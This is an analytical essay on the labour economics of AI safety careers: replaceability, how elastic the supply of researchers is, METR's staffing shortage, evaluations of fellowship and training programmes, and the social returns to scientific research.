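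Supply is therefore much less elastic in the first year than in the tenth, so *a* has to be estimated for a specific year. Suppose σ is 0.5 at first and 4.5 after a decade, with δ at 1.5 throughout. A recruit adds 0.75 of a researcher at first but 0.25 after a decade, because her presence has slightly discouraged others from training for the field. A post that a donor keeps funding adds 0.25 at first and 0.75 after a decade. This favours recruits if the most important years for AI safety are close, and gives donors a reason to commit early and for a long time.

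The NIH budget shows what happens when funding grows faster than the supply of researchers. Supporters in Congress wanted to double it over ten years, but the Clinton administration chose five, and after the doubling ended in 2003 the budget stayed roughly flat. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) found that the surge and sudden slowdown caused substantial adjustment problems in the market for researchers. They also judged that the extra money did little to improve the poor career prospects that put young people off science. They recommended steady growth rather than doublings, with bridge funding for researchers facing gaps in funding.

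When an agency cuts the number of grants, researchers respond in the short run by each submitting more proposals. Applications can therefore rise while the number of willing researchers stays the same. Similarly, when an AI safety programme receives thousands of applications, many of the applicants may also be applying to other safety programmes.

None of these studies gives a value of σ for AI safety, and results from other occupations, several of which O'Keeffe-O'Donovan lists, are no substitute. Estimates of how total employment responds to pay run from 0.13 to 0.45, but they mostly reflect choices about whether to work at all, and people switch jobs more readily than they stop working. One study of teachers at individual Norwegian schools put the elasticity at 1.4. For nurses at individual American hospitals, one study found 1.3 to 3.8 and a later one 0.1. Economists with good data disagree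 this much about nurses, so a precise figure for AI safety, a field of a few thousand people who do many different jobs, would be unreliable.

### When pay does not adjust

Both formulas assume that pay falls when workers are plentiful and rises when they are scarce. Where pay doesn't adjust this way, one recruit or one funded post can add no researchers at all or one full researcher.

In Britain the number of training places for doctors and barristers is close to fixed, and more good candidates apply than can get in. One more applicant changes who gets a place but not the total, so *a* is about zero. A binding minimum wage has the same effect, because employers have no reason to create jobs when extra applicants can't bring pay down. Nonprofits often behave this way too. An organisation with 400 good applicants for one post seldom cuts the advertised salary to hire two people.

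O'Keeffe-O'Donovan shows that the answer can change within one career. A student who enters medical school takes a place that somebody else would have filled. Once she has qualified, she enters a market where hospitals can vary how many doctors they hire, and he thinks she then adds about half a doctor. Gregory Lewis had estimated 0.6. The career stage matters for *b* too. If a school-leaver gives up medicine for AI safety, the country will have almost as many doctors as before, but it will have noticeably less medical capacity if a qualified doctor does the same.

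Some employers, at the other extreme, hire everyone who is good enough. *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, a 2013 blog post by Kuhn, calls this threshold hiring. Its example is Jane Street, a trading firm that by Kuhn's account was growing as fast as it could find people able to do the work. Someone who takes a job there doesn't displace anyone, so *a* is about one. δ is infinite, because the firm wants every qualified person it can get at the going rate. A donor who offered Jane Street the money for another trader would add nobody, because the firm already had the money.

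Paul Christiano, later a prominent AI safety researcher, asked in a comment on Kuhn's post how the firm had chosen its hiring threshold. A trading firm hires people who will earn more than they cost, which depends on how many others across the industry are doing similar trades. As more people enter finance, the profit from an extra trader falls and firms gradually raise the bar. A new hire therefore keeps nobody out immediately but makes it slightly harder for others to get in later. Christiano expected the total effect to be much closer to the ordinary formula's result than to one extra trader per hire.

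He seems right about finance, where firms compete for the same profits. His argument is weaker where an employer has far more work than people to do it, because the value of each additional hire then falls slowly and the employer has little reason to change its hiring bar. An outsider can find out, at least roughly, how much work is waiting.

### The argument over replaceability

80,000 Hours had helped popularize the idea of replaceability in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Some people in the movement had concluded that taking a job in a harmful industry does no harm, because somebody else would otherwise take it, and that taking a job at an excellent charity does no good for the same reason. Kuhn was attacking these conclusions.

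Kuhn thought that this conclusion was usually wrong or impossible to check. He cited threshold hiring and the ordinary formula, in which a worker's effect is zero only if demand doesn't respond to pay at all or supply responds without limit. He added that hiring is too opaque for anyone to trace what would have happened otherwise. Christiano disagreed with this last point, arguing that if the details are hidden, the sensible default is the economist's fraction, and that not knowing them is no special reason to assume each worker adds exactly one.

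Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, commented on the same post that the organisation had only ever claimed that a worker's true effect was smaller than it looked. He estimated that one extra worker in an ordinary market creates between 0.2 and 0.8 jobs.

In an article the following year, O'Keeffe-O'Donovan tried to place different fields within that range. In banking and consulting, people can easily take their skills elsewhere, so supply is elastic and a newcomer adds less than half a job. In charities, a newcomer adds between 0.5 and 1 job, because staff care about the work and seldom leave over a small drop in pay. He did not use the formula for very specialised jobs. For example, GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had said publicly that it struggled to find people who met its criteria, so a person it hired would raise its staff by close to one.

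These placements are informed guesses, as he acknowledged. The one for charities is also less certain than it looks, because it assumes that charities create posts as pay falls. If they keep pay the same and turn good applicants away, the right answer is close to zero. Strong commitment makes staff reluctant to leave and also attracts many applicants.

In 2015 Todd went further than he had in the comments, conceding in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* that the organisation had sometimes oversimplified the idea, including by suggesting that a worker's direct effect is typically near zero. He stressed that employers often leave a skilled job empty when their first choice declines, and that the first choice may be much better than the second. He also wrote that even if the true effect is only half of a large apparent benefit, it is still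 large. He apologised because the old argument might have put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including his own.

By then, nearly everyone in the exchange accepted a number between zero and one that varies by job. They still disagreed about whether a jobseeker can learn enough to do better than a default of about a half. Todd suggested asking the employer what it would do if the jobseeker turned the job down.

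### What the next-best candidate does

The person who would otherwise have had the job can take another one, and this can raise *a*. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a chain of such moves among software developers. The newcomer takes a job at charity A. The next-best candidate goes to charity B instead, and the person B would have hired goes to charity C, where he replaces someone barely qualified. All three charities end up with slightly better staff.

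The chain adds to the number of people in the field only if it ends in a post that would have stayed empty. Suppose that a displaced candidate for a safety job has a 20 percent chance of filling such a post, a 50 percent chance of displacing another candidate, and a 30 percent chance of leaving for ordinary work. Let *v* be the average number of researchers the field keeps for each person displaced. Then *v* = 0.2 + 0.5 × *v*, so *v* = 0.4. In the mathematician's example, she displaced someone half the time, and everyone she displaced left the field. With this chain in place, *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

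The gains in quality are easy to overcount. If ability matters equally in all three jobs, the improvements at A, B and C add up to the difference between the newcomer and the person who drops off the end of the chain, however long the chain is. But comparing her only with the runner-up at charity A, who may be nearly as good, would miss most of that difference.

The elasticity formula already allows for chains inside a field, because it counts total employment after everyone has moved. Adding the chain's effect to the formula's estimate of *a* would therefore count it twice. Tracing the chain is the better method for someone who knows the particular employers and candidates, but the formula is better if they know only the field.

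### Junior and senior researchers in 2026

AI safety in 2026 has many newcomers seeking posts and too few people who could lead them, so a single value of *a* would mislead almost everyone. Research fellowships, which place newcomers with experienced mentors, will probably produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates this year. Many accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Even if the field already had 3,000 people and grew by 30 percent in a year, it would add only 900 posts. Some fellows attend more than one programme or already have jobs, but fellows still seem to far outnumber openings.

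Money for salaries is only part of the reason. Experienced supervisors are also scarce, so organisations look for juniors who can work almost unaided, and few can. For a typical fellowship graduate, the closest comparison is the fixed number of training places, with *a* near zero in the short run. (The next question is whether the programmes bring in people who would not have come anyway.) An exceptional graduate, however, may fill a place that would otherwise have stayed empty. Several fellowships took fewer people than they had room for, which suggests that they too hire by threshold.

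Experienced researchers face a very different market. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, had 35 staff in August 2026 and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that she would like a team many times larger and that METR could raise the money, but was limited by the supply of people. These details come from 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview. METR researcher Neev Parikh said the shortage already restricted which questions the team could study.

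METR's hiring is close to pure threshold hiring. Recruiting a researcher it wants therefore adds nearly one person to its staff, while funding another post there adds almost nobody. Christiano's objection matters little for now, because an organisation that wants to grow to several times its current size won't raise its hiring standard after a few hires.

Barnes has an interest in attracting applicants, and an unfilled job at $503,000 could mean that very few suitable people exist or that they earn more elsewhere. METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those at the top AI companies, but it offers no shares, which can be worth a great deal to an early employee. A large enough salary might therefore still attract some people. METR's president, Chris Painter, suggested in the same interview that more company staff might also join if governments set clear rules for the work. If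 he is right, people respond to the job's standing as well as its pay, much as Baumol's Romans did.

Governments are already adding to the demand. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that Illinois passed a law in July requiring outside audits of large AI developers. A stricter bill in Massachusetts would require yearly audits and an independent assessment of catastrophic risk about every four months. Supporters of such laws told her that too few people have the skills to carry them out, although one, Nat Purser of the audit-standards nonprofit AVERI, did not think the problem insurmountable. Some companies are hiring evaluators voluntarily. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. According to Irwin, the team serves only that company and has six people, about a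 sixth of METR's staff in August.

Anthropic also holds that evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate. This rule is sensible, but it probably shrinks the pool of eligible evaluators further, because many of the people who understand these systems best have worked at an AI company and been paid partly in shares.

If the law fixes the number of audits and companies must buy them at any price, δ is close to zero. While there are too few auditors, each new one does work that would otherwise not get done. Once there are enough, an extra one adds almost nothing, and fees fall. A shortage better describes late 2026, but a student who starts training now may qualify after it has ended.

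An organisation can have a high *a* without adding anyone to the field. If METR's next recruit comes from an AI company's safety team, safety research gains nobody unless the company replaces her. The move may still be worthwhile if she can publish work at an independent evaluator that she couldn't publish as a company employee. If she comes from capability research, the field gains a researcher, and *F* in the main equation is the value of capability work, which may be negative.

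Some senior recruits add more than one person to safety research. Suppose a mathematician who has run a research group can supervise four juniors who would otherwise have gone into ordinary jobs, and their salaries are funded. Safety research then gains five people. If her university doesn't replace her, *a* is 5, *b* is 1, and the net value is 5 × *S* − *F* − 4 × *E*. Neither elasticity formula can produce a number above one, because both treat researchers as interchangeable and so leave out the possibility that hiring one makes it worth hiring another. *S* here is an average over four beginners and a supervisor with less time for her own research, so it should be lower than for an experienced researcher working alone.

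The ranges below are judgements, because nobody has measured these fractions for AI safety. Each row covers the first year or two after the hire.

| Who joins | Closest case | One recruit adds | One funded post adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical fellowship graduate | Fixed number of posts | 0 to 0.3 | 0.7 to 1 with a supervisor, little without one |
| Researcher who can already work alone | Ordinary labour market | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
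| Senior researcher or evaluator above the bar | Threshold hiring | 0.8 to 1, more if she supervises others | 0 to 0.2 |

A donor who pays for junior posts should therefore check who will supervise them, and one who offers money to an employer like METR should ask what it would do with it besides advertise another job. The mathematician has to work out which row describes her case. Todd would advise her to ask the employer what it would do if she refused, but she would learn more by asking what happened the last time its first choice turned a job down, and whether anyone is doing that job now.

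## Judging whether training programmes bring in people who would not have come anyway

Training programmes usually advertise a placement rate, the share of their graduates who now work in AI safety. To learn how many researchers a programme has added, a donor also needs to know whether each graduate would have entered the field anyway and whether the employer would otherwise have hired someone just as good.

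Suppose 100 people finish a programme and 80 of them take jobs in AI safety. If 60 of the 80 would have found such jobs without it, the programme brought in 20 people. If 10 of those 20 took jobs that would otherwise have gone to equally good candidates, and those candidates went into other work, safety research gained 10 researchers. The placement rate does not measure this gain, since it would be 80 percent even if the programme had added nobody.

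The earlier ranges for *a* deal with the employers' side. Nearly all the evidence that programmes collect concerns the participants.

### What the programmes publish

In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 talent programmes, including MATS, BlueDot Impact and AI Safety Camp. The auditor used AI to search the programmes' public pages and checked every figure against the live page. None of the 17 had published data on a comparison group, such as a follow-up of rejected applicants. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results, one gave a full cost per outcome, and none had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began. Programmes that discussed what would have happened without them relied on asking the participants.

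The audit covered only public material, so it doesn't prove that no private evaluations exist. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, replied that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS and never published them. Those investigations may reassure Coefficient Giving, but other donors can't check them. Another programme, ML4Good, responded to the audit by publishing an assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application.

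Kidd's main defence was that MATS aims to get the strongest applicants it can find into safety careers as fast as possible, and he accepts that many would have arrived eventually. This is a reasonable aim, but speeding someone up adds less research than recruiting someone who would never have come. If a graduate would have entered the field a year later and then worked in it for ten years, the programme has added one year of research, or a tenth of a career. Kidd expects human-level AI within a few years, and if only the next four years matter, a year's head start adds a quarter of what a new researcher would.

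He also argued that the real goal is a lower risk of catastrophe, which nobody can observe in the near term, and that proxies for it may mislead. This is a serious problem for estimating *S*, the value of a safety researcher, but much less of a problem for counting researchers, because anyone can check on LinkedIn whether an applicant works at a safety organisation eighteen months later.

### What the main evaluations found

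In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people, or 46 percent, replied. Of these, 78 percent were working on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, including 29 percent who were doing research independently. About 85 alumni did not reply, and those who had left the field had less reason to. The true share working on alignment could therefore be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of those 85 were, to 90 percent, if all of them were.

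Some evidence suggests that the survey made the programme look better than it was. Among respondents, 35 had jobs or internships in alignment and one in capability research. Using longer-run career data, MATS has since reported a ratio of eight safety jobs to one capability job among its alumni. Later cohorts or a different way of classifying jobs may explain part of the gap.

The same survey found that 30 percent of respondents would have attended without any stipend. People willing to work unpaid for months on AI safety would probably have kept trying to enter the field, though some might have failed. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 scholars what they might have done instead, allowing several answers, 24 percent mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor and 13 percent mentioned it with one. But 78 percent of the alumni in the 2024 survey said their publication "possibly"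 or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Because that figure combines two very different degrees of confidence, it doesn't show how many people were fairly sure.

A stricter measure gives a lower number. MATS found that 61 percent of 36 scholars who stayed on for an extension of the programme in 2024 were in full-time safety work within five months.

The 2025 successor to the alumni survey received 123 replies. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and treats the results as an upper bound. The table in its write-up puts the share at safety organisations between 83 and 100 percent in every cohort, but the accompanying text gives 50 to 80 percent or more, so neither figure is reliable. The answers about how MATS helped are more informative. Respondents most often mentioned better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger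 résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). New skills can make someone useful who was not useful before, whereas a better résumé may only help them get a job that another candidate would otherwise have taken.

BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, knows more about what its participants were doing and wanted to do beforehand. It accepted 342 people onto an alignment course in 2022. Two years later it sent them a survey and also looked each of them up online, so missing replies matter less. Only 18 had been working on AI safety when they applied, and 123 were now doing so roughly full-time. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field. The other 20 had shown no interest in such a career, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not have entered the field without the course.

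Twenty is a more believable estimate of the course's effect than 105, but it could be too low if some of the 85 needed the course to act on their plans, or too high if some of the 20 changed their minds for other reasons. One possible reason is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which made AI a far more prominent subject. The course made no offer to 108 of its 450 applicants, and looking them up as well would have provided a rough comparison group. Jamie Bernardi, who ran the course, was therefore too pessimistic when he wrote in 2024 that people take a course because the topic already interests them, so nobody can know which later steps it caused.

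AI Safety Camp, which places newcomers in part-time online research teams, paid the research firm Arb $10,000 for an outside assessment. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote it, disclose that Arb's directors had attended the camp and that the camp's organisers commented on a draft. They traced 101 participants from three camps and found that 21 had first published on AI after the camp, not counting their camp projects. Excluding people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field left eight, or 7.9 percent of the 101.

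Holton and Yagudin also surveyed participants from all the camps. Four of the 24 who answered called the camp pivotal to their move into alignment research, but about 225 others did not answer. If the camp was pivotal for none of them, the rate drops to 1.6 percent. Holton and Yagudin settled on an estimate of 5 to 10 percent, with 70 percent confidence.

This is the most careful published estimate, and it still depends on guessing people's motives from their publication records. The participants were already interested in AI safety, and many people who go into research publish for the first time within a few years, with or without a camp. One publication is also a low bar for calling someone a researcher. But Holton expected to find almost nobody whose path had really changed, and he found several clear cases. BlueDot's 20 out of 342 is about 6 percent, in the same range. LASR Labs, a research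 programme in the same audit, advertises that 90 percent of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security.

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by Asya, describes a 2023 survey of 329 people by her team at the funder Coefficient Giving. Sixty percent named at least one programme or organisation that the team funded among the four biggest influences on their careers. The survey went to people who were already doing relevant work or seemed likely to, so it missed those who attended the same programmes and then did something else. One colleague Asya quotes in support says that a fellowship and a grant made him useful much sooner, but that he would probably have found his way into AI governance regardless.

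Adding up such claims across programmes also counts some new researchers more than once, because two fellowships can each report the same person as a success. A separate review of 647 alumni profiles from nine fellowships found that 139 of those people had attended at least one other fellowship.

### Comparing applicants on either side of the cut-off

Most programmes reject far more people than they admit, and they keep the applications. Evaluators can therefore use regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above the admission cut-off with those just below it. The two groups should be almost equally able and motivated, so a clear difference in their later careers is probably due to the programme.

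Suppose a fellowship admits every applicant who scores at least 70, and applicants' scores are spread evenly between 50 and 90. Eighteen months later, a researcher checks which applicants work full-time in AI safety.

| Score | Admitted | Working in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60 | No | 10% |
| 60 to 70 | No | 30% |
| 70 to 80 | Yes | 60% |
| 80 to 90 | Yes | 80% |

On average, 70 percent of admitted applicants and 20 percent of rejected ones work in AI safety, a difference of 50 percentage points. Most of this difference arises because stronger applicants are more likely to enter the field with or without the fellowship. Comparing only the two middle bands reduces it to 30 points, but applicants who scored 75 are still stronger than those who scored 65. Within each group, the share working in the field rises by two points for every extra mark, so the researcher can extend both trends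 to the cut-off score of 70. There they give 40 percent for rejected applicants and 50 percent for admitted ones, which puts the fellowship's effect at 10 points. Of every 100 people admitted near the cut-off, 50 now work in AI safety, but the fellowship brought in only about 10 of them.

If some people decline their offers and others get in from a waiting list, we divide the 10-point difference by how much crossing the line raises an applicant's chance of attending. If it raises that chance by 80 points, the effect of attending is 10 ÷ 0.8, or 12.5 points.

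The auditor proposed applying this to past cohorts, using scores that programmes already hold, with the applicants' consent or another proper legal basis. It would need some adapting for MATS. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, according to MATS (2026). A composite score decided which 600 or so reached the final stage, where mentors ranked the applicants they wanted, and about 120 received offers. The score's only sharp cut-off was at about 600th place, and applicants who barely cleared it almost never got an offer, so clearing it changed very little. A better comparison would be between the 63 people on the waiting list and the lowest-ranked fellows chosen by the same mentors.

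Small cohorts are a harder problem. With 60 people in each group and about half entering the field, chance can easily produce a gap of 18 percentage points, which would hide a true effect of 10. Reliably detecting a 10-point effect takes nearly 400 people per group in a simple comparison, and usually more with regression discontinuity. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time. The auditor therefore suggested pooling data from several programmes, which would estimate their average effect but not show which ones work. A single small study would probably be inconclusive, and one commenter feared that readers would take such a result as proof of failure.

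#### How well selection predicts success

The comparison works only if people near the line are alike, and there is decent evidence that selectors can't tell them apart. In an appendix to LawrenceC's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, an anonymous senior researcher listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 who already cared about AI safety, and rated how promising each had seemed at the time and seemed now. The average change was only 0.05 on a ten-point scale, but the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37, which is large given that most ratings fell between 5 and 8. The two people who now looked best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

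One person made both sets of ratings in hindsight. Knowing how a career turned out probably biases the rater's memory of a first impression towards that outcome, so the real first impressions may have been even less accurate.

MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared application records with the ratings that mentors later gave to fellows. In three successive cohorts of 55 to 67 people, the applications explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in ratings. A coding test helped predict who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. Applications would probably predict more across the whole pool, because mentors rated only people who had already passed the selection. But MATS calls fine ranking among the top fifth of applicants "largely guesswork". This makes selection harder, but it also makes it easier to compare fellows with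 applicants who narrowly missed a place.

MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* found that reviewers' scores for an applicant's publication record were a fairly consistent predictor of whether that person would publish after the programme. A programme that admits people who have already published will therefore tend to have graduates who publish, even if it teaches them nothing.

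#### Objections to the method

An ML4Good organiser objected that comparing the 15th applicant with the 16th would miss the three best participants in a group of 15, who are the main reason the programme exists and may achieve more than the other 12 combined. The auditor answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make the most difference to those near the cutoff. Nobody has the data to settle this. The method can show a donor whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, which is often the decision at hand, but not whether the programme should exist.

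Other commenters wanted a lottery among the best applicants, which would show the programme's effect on all of them. Kidd replied that mentors volunteer their time and insist on choosing their fellows, and that results would take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are fair objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to a study of past applicants, which wouldn't change who was admitted.

Comparing accepted and rejected applicants does not show whether employers would have found someone as good without the programme. If a graduate beats a rejected applicant to the only vacancy, the comparison shows a gain even though the field has the same number of researchers. The comparison can also understate a programme's effect when narrowly rejected applicants enter the field through a rival fellowship.

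Only employers can say what they would have done without a programme's graduate, and none of the 17 programmes has published this information from them. 80,000 Hours came closest with its headhunting service, noting 15 cases in which an organisation hired someone it had not otherwise been considering. A programme could ask each hiring manager who else was on the shortlist and what would have happened without the graduate.

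### The cost of one added researcher

BlueDot's course cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 for all 342. That is about £1,200 for each of the 123 of them now in the field. The figure rises to £1,400 if we leave out the 18 who were already in the field, and to £7,500 if we count only the 20 who had no earlier interest.

Holton and Yagudin assumed that AI Safety Camp has about 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000. Their middle estimates are $12,000 and $30,000 per added researcher. The first combines the low budget with a 5 percent success rate, and the second combines the high budget with a 10 percent rate. The other two combinations give the full range of $6,000 to $60,000. At the 1.6 percent rate from their survey, the cost per added researcher would be roughly $37,000 to $187,000.

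None of these figures includes the participants' time. Suppose each participant spends 100 hours on the camp, and each hour is worth $50. Their time is then worth $5,000 each and $500,000 in total, more than the camp's budget. Including it raises the middle estimate of the cost per added researcher from $12,000 to $112,000 at a 5 percent success rate, and from $30,000 to $80,000 at 10 percent. These higher figures are probably too high, because many participants give up leisure instead of paid work and some of the projects are useful research. Even at half the hourly value, though, their time would cost $250,000, about four times the camp's lower budget and nearly as much as its higher one.

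Some evaluations use a unit other than the researcher. Future Academy, a related careers programme that did have a control group, spent $229,726, or about $11,000 per fellow. It estimated that it spent about $10,000 per "counterfactual expected career contribution". To calculate these contributions, an evaluator scores a person's expected contribution before and after the programme and multiplies the change by a guess at the programme's influence, so the result can be no more reliable than that guess. For example, a rise from 2 to 10 with an influence of 0.1 counts as 0.8.

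A full-time fellowship costs more per place. A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* implied that adding one person to a MATS cohort costs $20,000 to $25,000. A three-month fellowship might spend $25,000 on each participant, including a $15,000 stipend. The stipend moves money from a donor to the participant, so the cost to society of the participant's time is the value of the work they would otherwise have done. At $100,000 a year, three months of that work is worth $25,000. If a mentor also gives 50 hours worth $200 each, the full cost per participant is $45,000, made up of $10,000 for running the programme, $25,000 for the participant's time and $10,000 for the mentor's.

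| Of 100 participants | Researchers added | Programme spending per added researcher | Full cost per added researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 enter the field, and all count as added | 80 | $31,000 | $56,000 |
| 30 would not have entered otherwise | 30 | $83,000 | $150,000 |
| 10 would not have entered otherwise | 10 | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| The same 10, each adding 0.3 of a researcher because posts are scarce | 3 | $833,000 | $1,500,000 |

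The bottom row uses the top of the earlier range for what a typical fellowship graduate adds. This case is pessimistic, but no published evidence from these programmes rules it out. It also leaves out the benefit of participants entering the field sooner. If the fellowship brings 40 other participants into the field a year early, and they too add 0.3 of a researcher each, safety research gains another 12 years of work per 100 participants.

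Rejected applicants also spend time applying. MATS had about 18 applicants for each offer in summer 2026. If each application took ten hours, that is about 180 hours per offer, worth about $9,000.

These are one-off costs, whereas a salary pays for a single year. An added researcher who costs $450,000 to produce costs $45,000 a year on top of her salary if she stays for ten years, and $225,000 a year if she leaves after two. A programme therefore has to track its alumni for much longer than eighteen months to work out its annual cost per researcher.

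## Valuing the work a recruit would otherwise have done

The cost estimates for training programmes priced a participant's time at $100,000 a year, the value of ordinary work. That may be far too low for someone who would otherwise have been a scientist, because other people use a scientist's discoveries without paying for them. For someone who would otherwise have made AI systems more powerful, it is unclear whether that work would have had positive or negative value. *F*, the value of a researcher in the old field, therefore depends mostly on what that field was.

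### Who the recruits are

No organisation publishes the previous jobs of everyone who enters AI risk research, so surveys of training programmes have to serve as a proxy. Of the 72 alumni who answered MATS's 2024 survey, 40 percent had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 40 percent a master's and 20 percent a doctorate. One respondent was about to pause a PhD to join Anthropic. Another thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in a machine-learning job. A third was a postdoctoral researcher on other topics who thought about alignment in their spare time.

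Recruits to policy and support roles are often older. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in technology, policy, operations, law, consulting and communications. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* found more than 300 researchers using the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar, up from 45 in 2022. Some probably added the tag to work they were already doing, in which case no other field lost them.

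Few recruits were established scientists before moving into AI risk reduction. A recruit with a bachelor's degree typically gives up a software job or the first years of a PhD, and the university will usually find another student for the PhD place. The rest of this section is mostly about the loss of a working scientist, which applies in full to perhaps a fifth of recruits.

### From universities to AI companies

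Universities have lost many AI researchers, but this loss should not automatically be counted against AI safety. The best data are in the Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, which summarizes a study that tracked 42,000 AI researchers over two decades by linking publication records to US Census Bureau data on jobs and pay. The share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. Over the same years, the earnings of the top 1 percent in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million, in 2015 dollars, while those of the top 1 percent in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000.

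Researchers began leaving universities at a faster rate around 2017, and most of the increase came from young researchers joining large, long-established firms. After a permanent move, researchers published 65 percent fewer papers a year and obtained 530 percent more patents. The percentage increase in patents is so large because academics patent so little, and the chance of patenting at all rose by only 6 percentage points. The fall in papers matters more here because papers are the part of a researcher's work that everyone can use for free.

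Professors are a small part of this movement. According to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*, Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin counted 211 AI faculty who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, or about 14 a year. Of these, 149 took industry jobs and 62 founded companies, but the count ends before the recent boom. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier and Chandar (2026) say that some of their colleagues have left Stanford and the University of Texas, but they give no total in the opening pages.

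Universities have lost researchers mostly to commercial AI rather than to risk research. By Olson's tally, about 3 percent of the staff at four leading AI companies work on safety. If academics who join those companies take jobs in the same proportions, about 97 of every 100 work on something else.

The data still help in choosing the right *F*. An AI researcher who turns down a safety job today is more likely to work at a company than teach at a university, so comparing her safety work with academic science would usually be a mistake. The mathematician's realistic alternative is still a university. She could also keep part of her old job. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) describes how companies used to let professors keep part-time posts and continue training graduate students, though professors disagree about whether such arrangements have become rarer.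 A safety organisation that offered such an arrangement would reduce the loss to her old field.

### How economists estimate the return to research

Adding up the costs and benefits of a single discovery is one way to value research, but it can overstate the typical return because economists rarely write case studies of failures. Zvi Griliches used this method in 1958 on hybrid corn, a success, and found that each dollar of research had returned about $7.

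In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Jones and Summers (2022) estimate the returns to research for the whole economy. They imagine that the United States stops all research and development for one year, then resumes exactly the same projects. The country saves a year of research spending but reaches every later level of income a year late. Total spending includes the failures, and total growth includes benefits that spread from one firm to another, so nobody has to trace them.

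Let *g* be the growth rate of income per person, *r* the discount rate (the rate at which future money loses value compared with money today) and *x* the share of national income spent on research. Then:

**Return per dollar = (*g* ÷ *r*) ÷ *x***

Jones and Summers use 1.8 percent for growth (*g*), 5 percent for the discount rate (*r*) and 2.7 percent for the share of income spent on research (*x*). Out of every $100 of income, the country spends $2.70 on research and becomes $1.80 a year richer for good. That permanent gain is worth $36 today, so each dollar of research returns $13.30. The return is $19.00 at a discount rate of 3.5 percent and $9.50 at 7 percent.

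This baseline leaves out the delay before research pays off. Jones and Summers put that delay at about three years for product development, six for applied research and 20 for basic research. The average weighted by spending is 6.5 years, which cuts the return to $9.60. A 20-year delay for all three would cut it to $4.90.

It also assumes that research causes all growth. New ideas often need new machines, so Jones and Summers try adding the cost of investment to the cost of research. The return falls to $5.30 per dollar using net private investment, at 4.0 percent of national income, and to $4.00 using a broader estimate of the investment that growth requires. These figures divide the gains between research and machines in proportion to their costs, which is only a convention. If firms can always buy more machines but can't easily get more ideas, then removing a dollar of research loses nearly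 all of the gain and saves only the money for the machines that would have gone with it. The return to research would then be close to $12 per dollar.

Some growth may need no investment, as when workers get better at a job by doing it. Jones and Summers conclude that it is hard to get an average return below $4, but they allow that half of productivity growth might need no investment, which would reduce their lowest figure to $2. This possibility deserves some weight because the growth economist Chad Jones has estimated that about half of American growth per person since the 1950s came from gains that cannot continue forever, such as rising education.

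Other corrections raise the return. Official statistics probably overstate inflation and understate growth because they miss some product improvements. Correcting for this bias, which one estimate puts at 0.65 percentage points a year, raises the return by 36 percent. National income also leaves out the value of living longer. *The Social Value of Science and Innovation Investments and Sources of Breakthroughs* (Jones, 2022), a summary of this work, puts the average return at $5 or more per dollar, and at $10 or more with health and other benefits included.

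### Why one more researcher is worth less than the average

The calculation divides all growth by all research, so it gives an average. One recruit removes one researcher, whose work could be worth less than that average for two reasons. Different teams may chase the same discovery, so losing one of them delays it only slightly. Ideas may also get harder to find as science advances. Jones and Summers cite Bloom and co-authors (2020), among others, for evidence that steady growth has required more and more research effort. If research effort grows by 2 percent a year while growth stays constant, growth per researcher halves every 35 years.

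A standard growth model includes both effects:

**Growth in technology = constant × *L*^λ × *T*^(φ − 1)**

*L* is the amount of research effort and *T* is the level of technology. The exponent λ (lambda) measures duplication. At 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and at 0.5 it raises it by only 41 percent. The exponent φ (phi) measures how past discoveries affect new ones. Below 1, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. In this model Jones and Summers find:

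**Marginal return ÷ average return = λ ÷ (1 + (λ − φ) × *g* ÷ *r*)**

Nobody knows φ, but choosing a value for it determines λ, because together they must reproduce observed growth. The table starts from the average return of $13.30.

| φ | λ | Marginal ÷ average | Marginal return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.35 | 0.81 | $10.80 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.68 | $9.00 |
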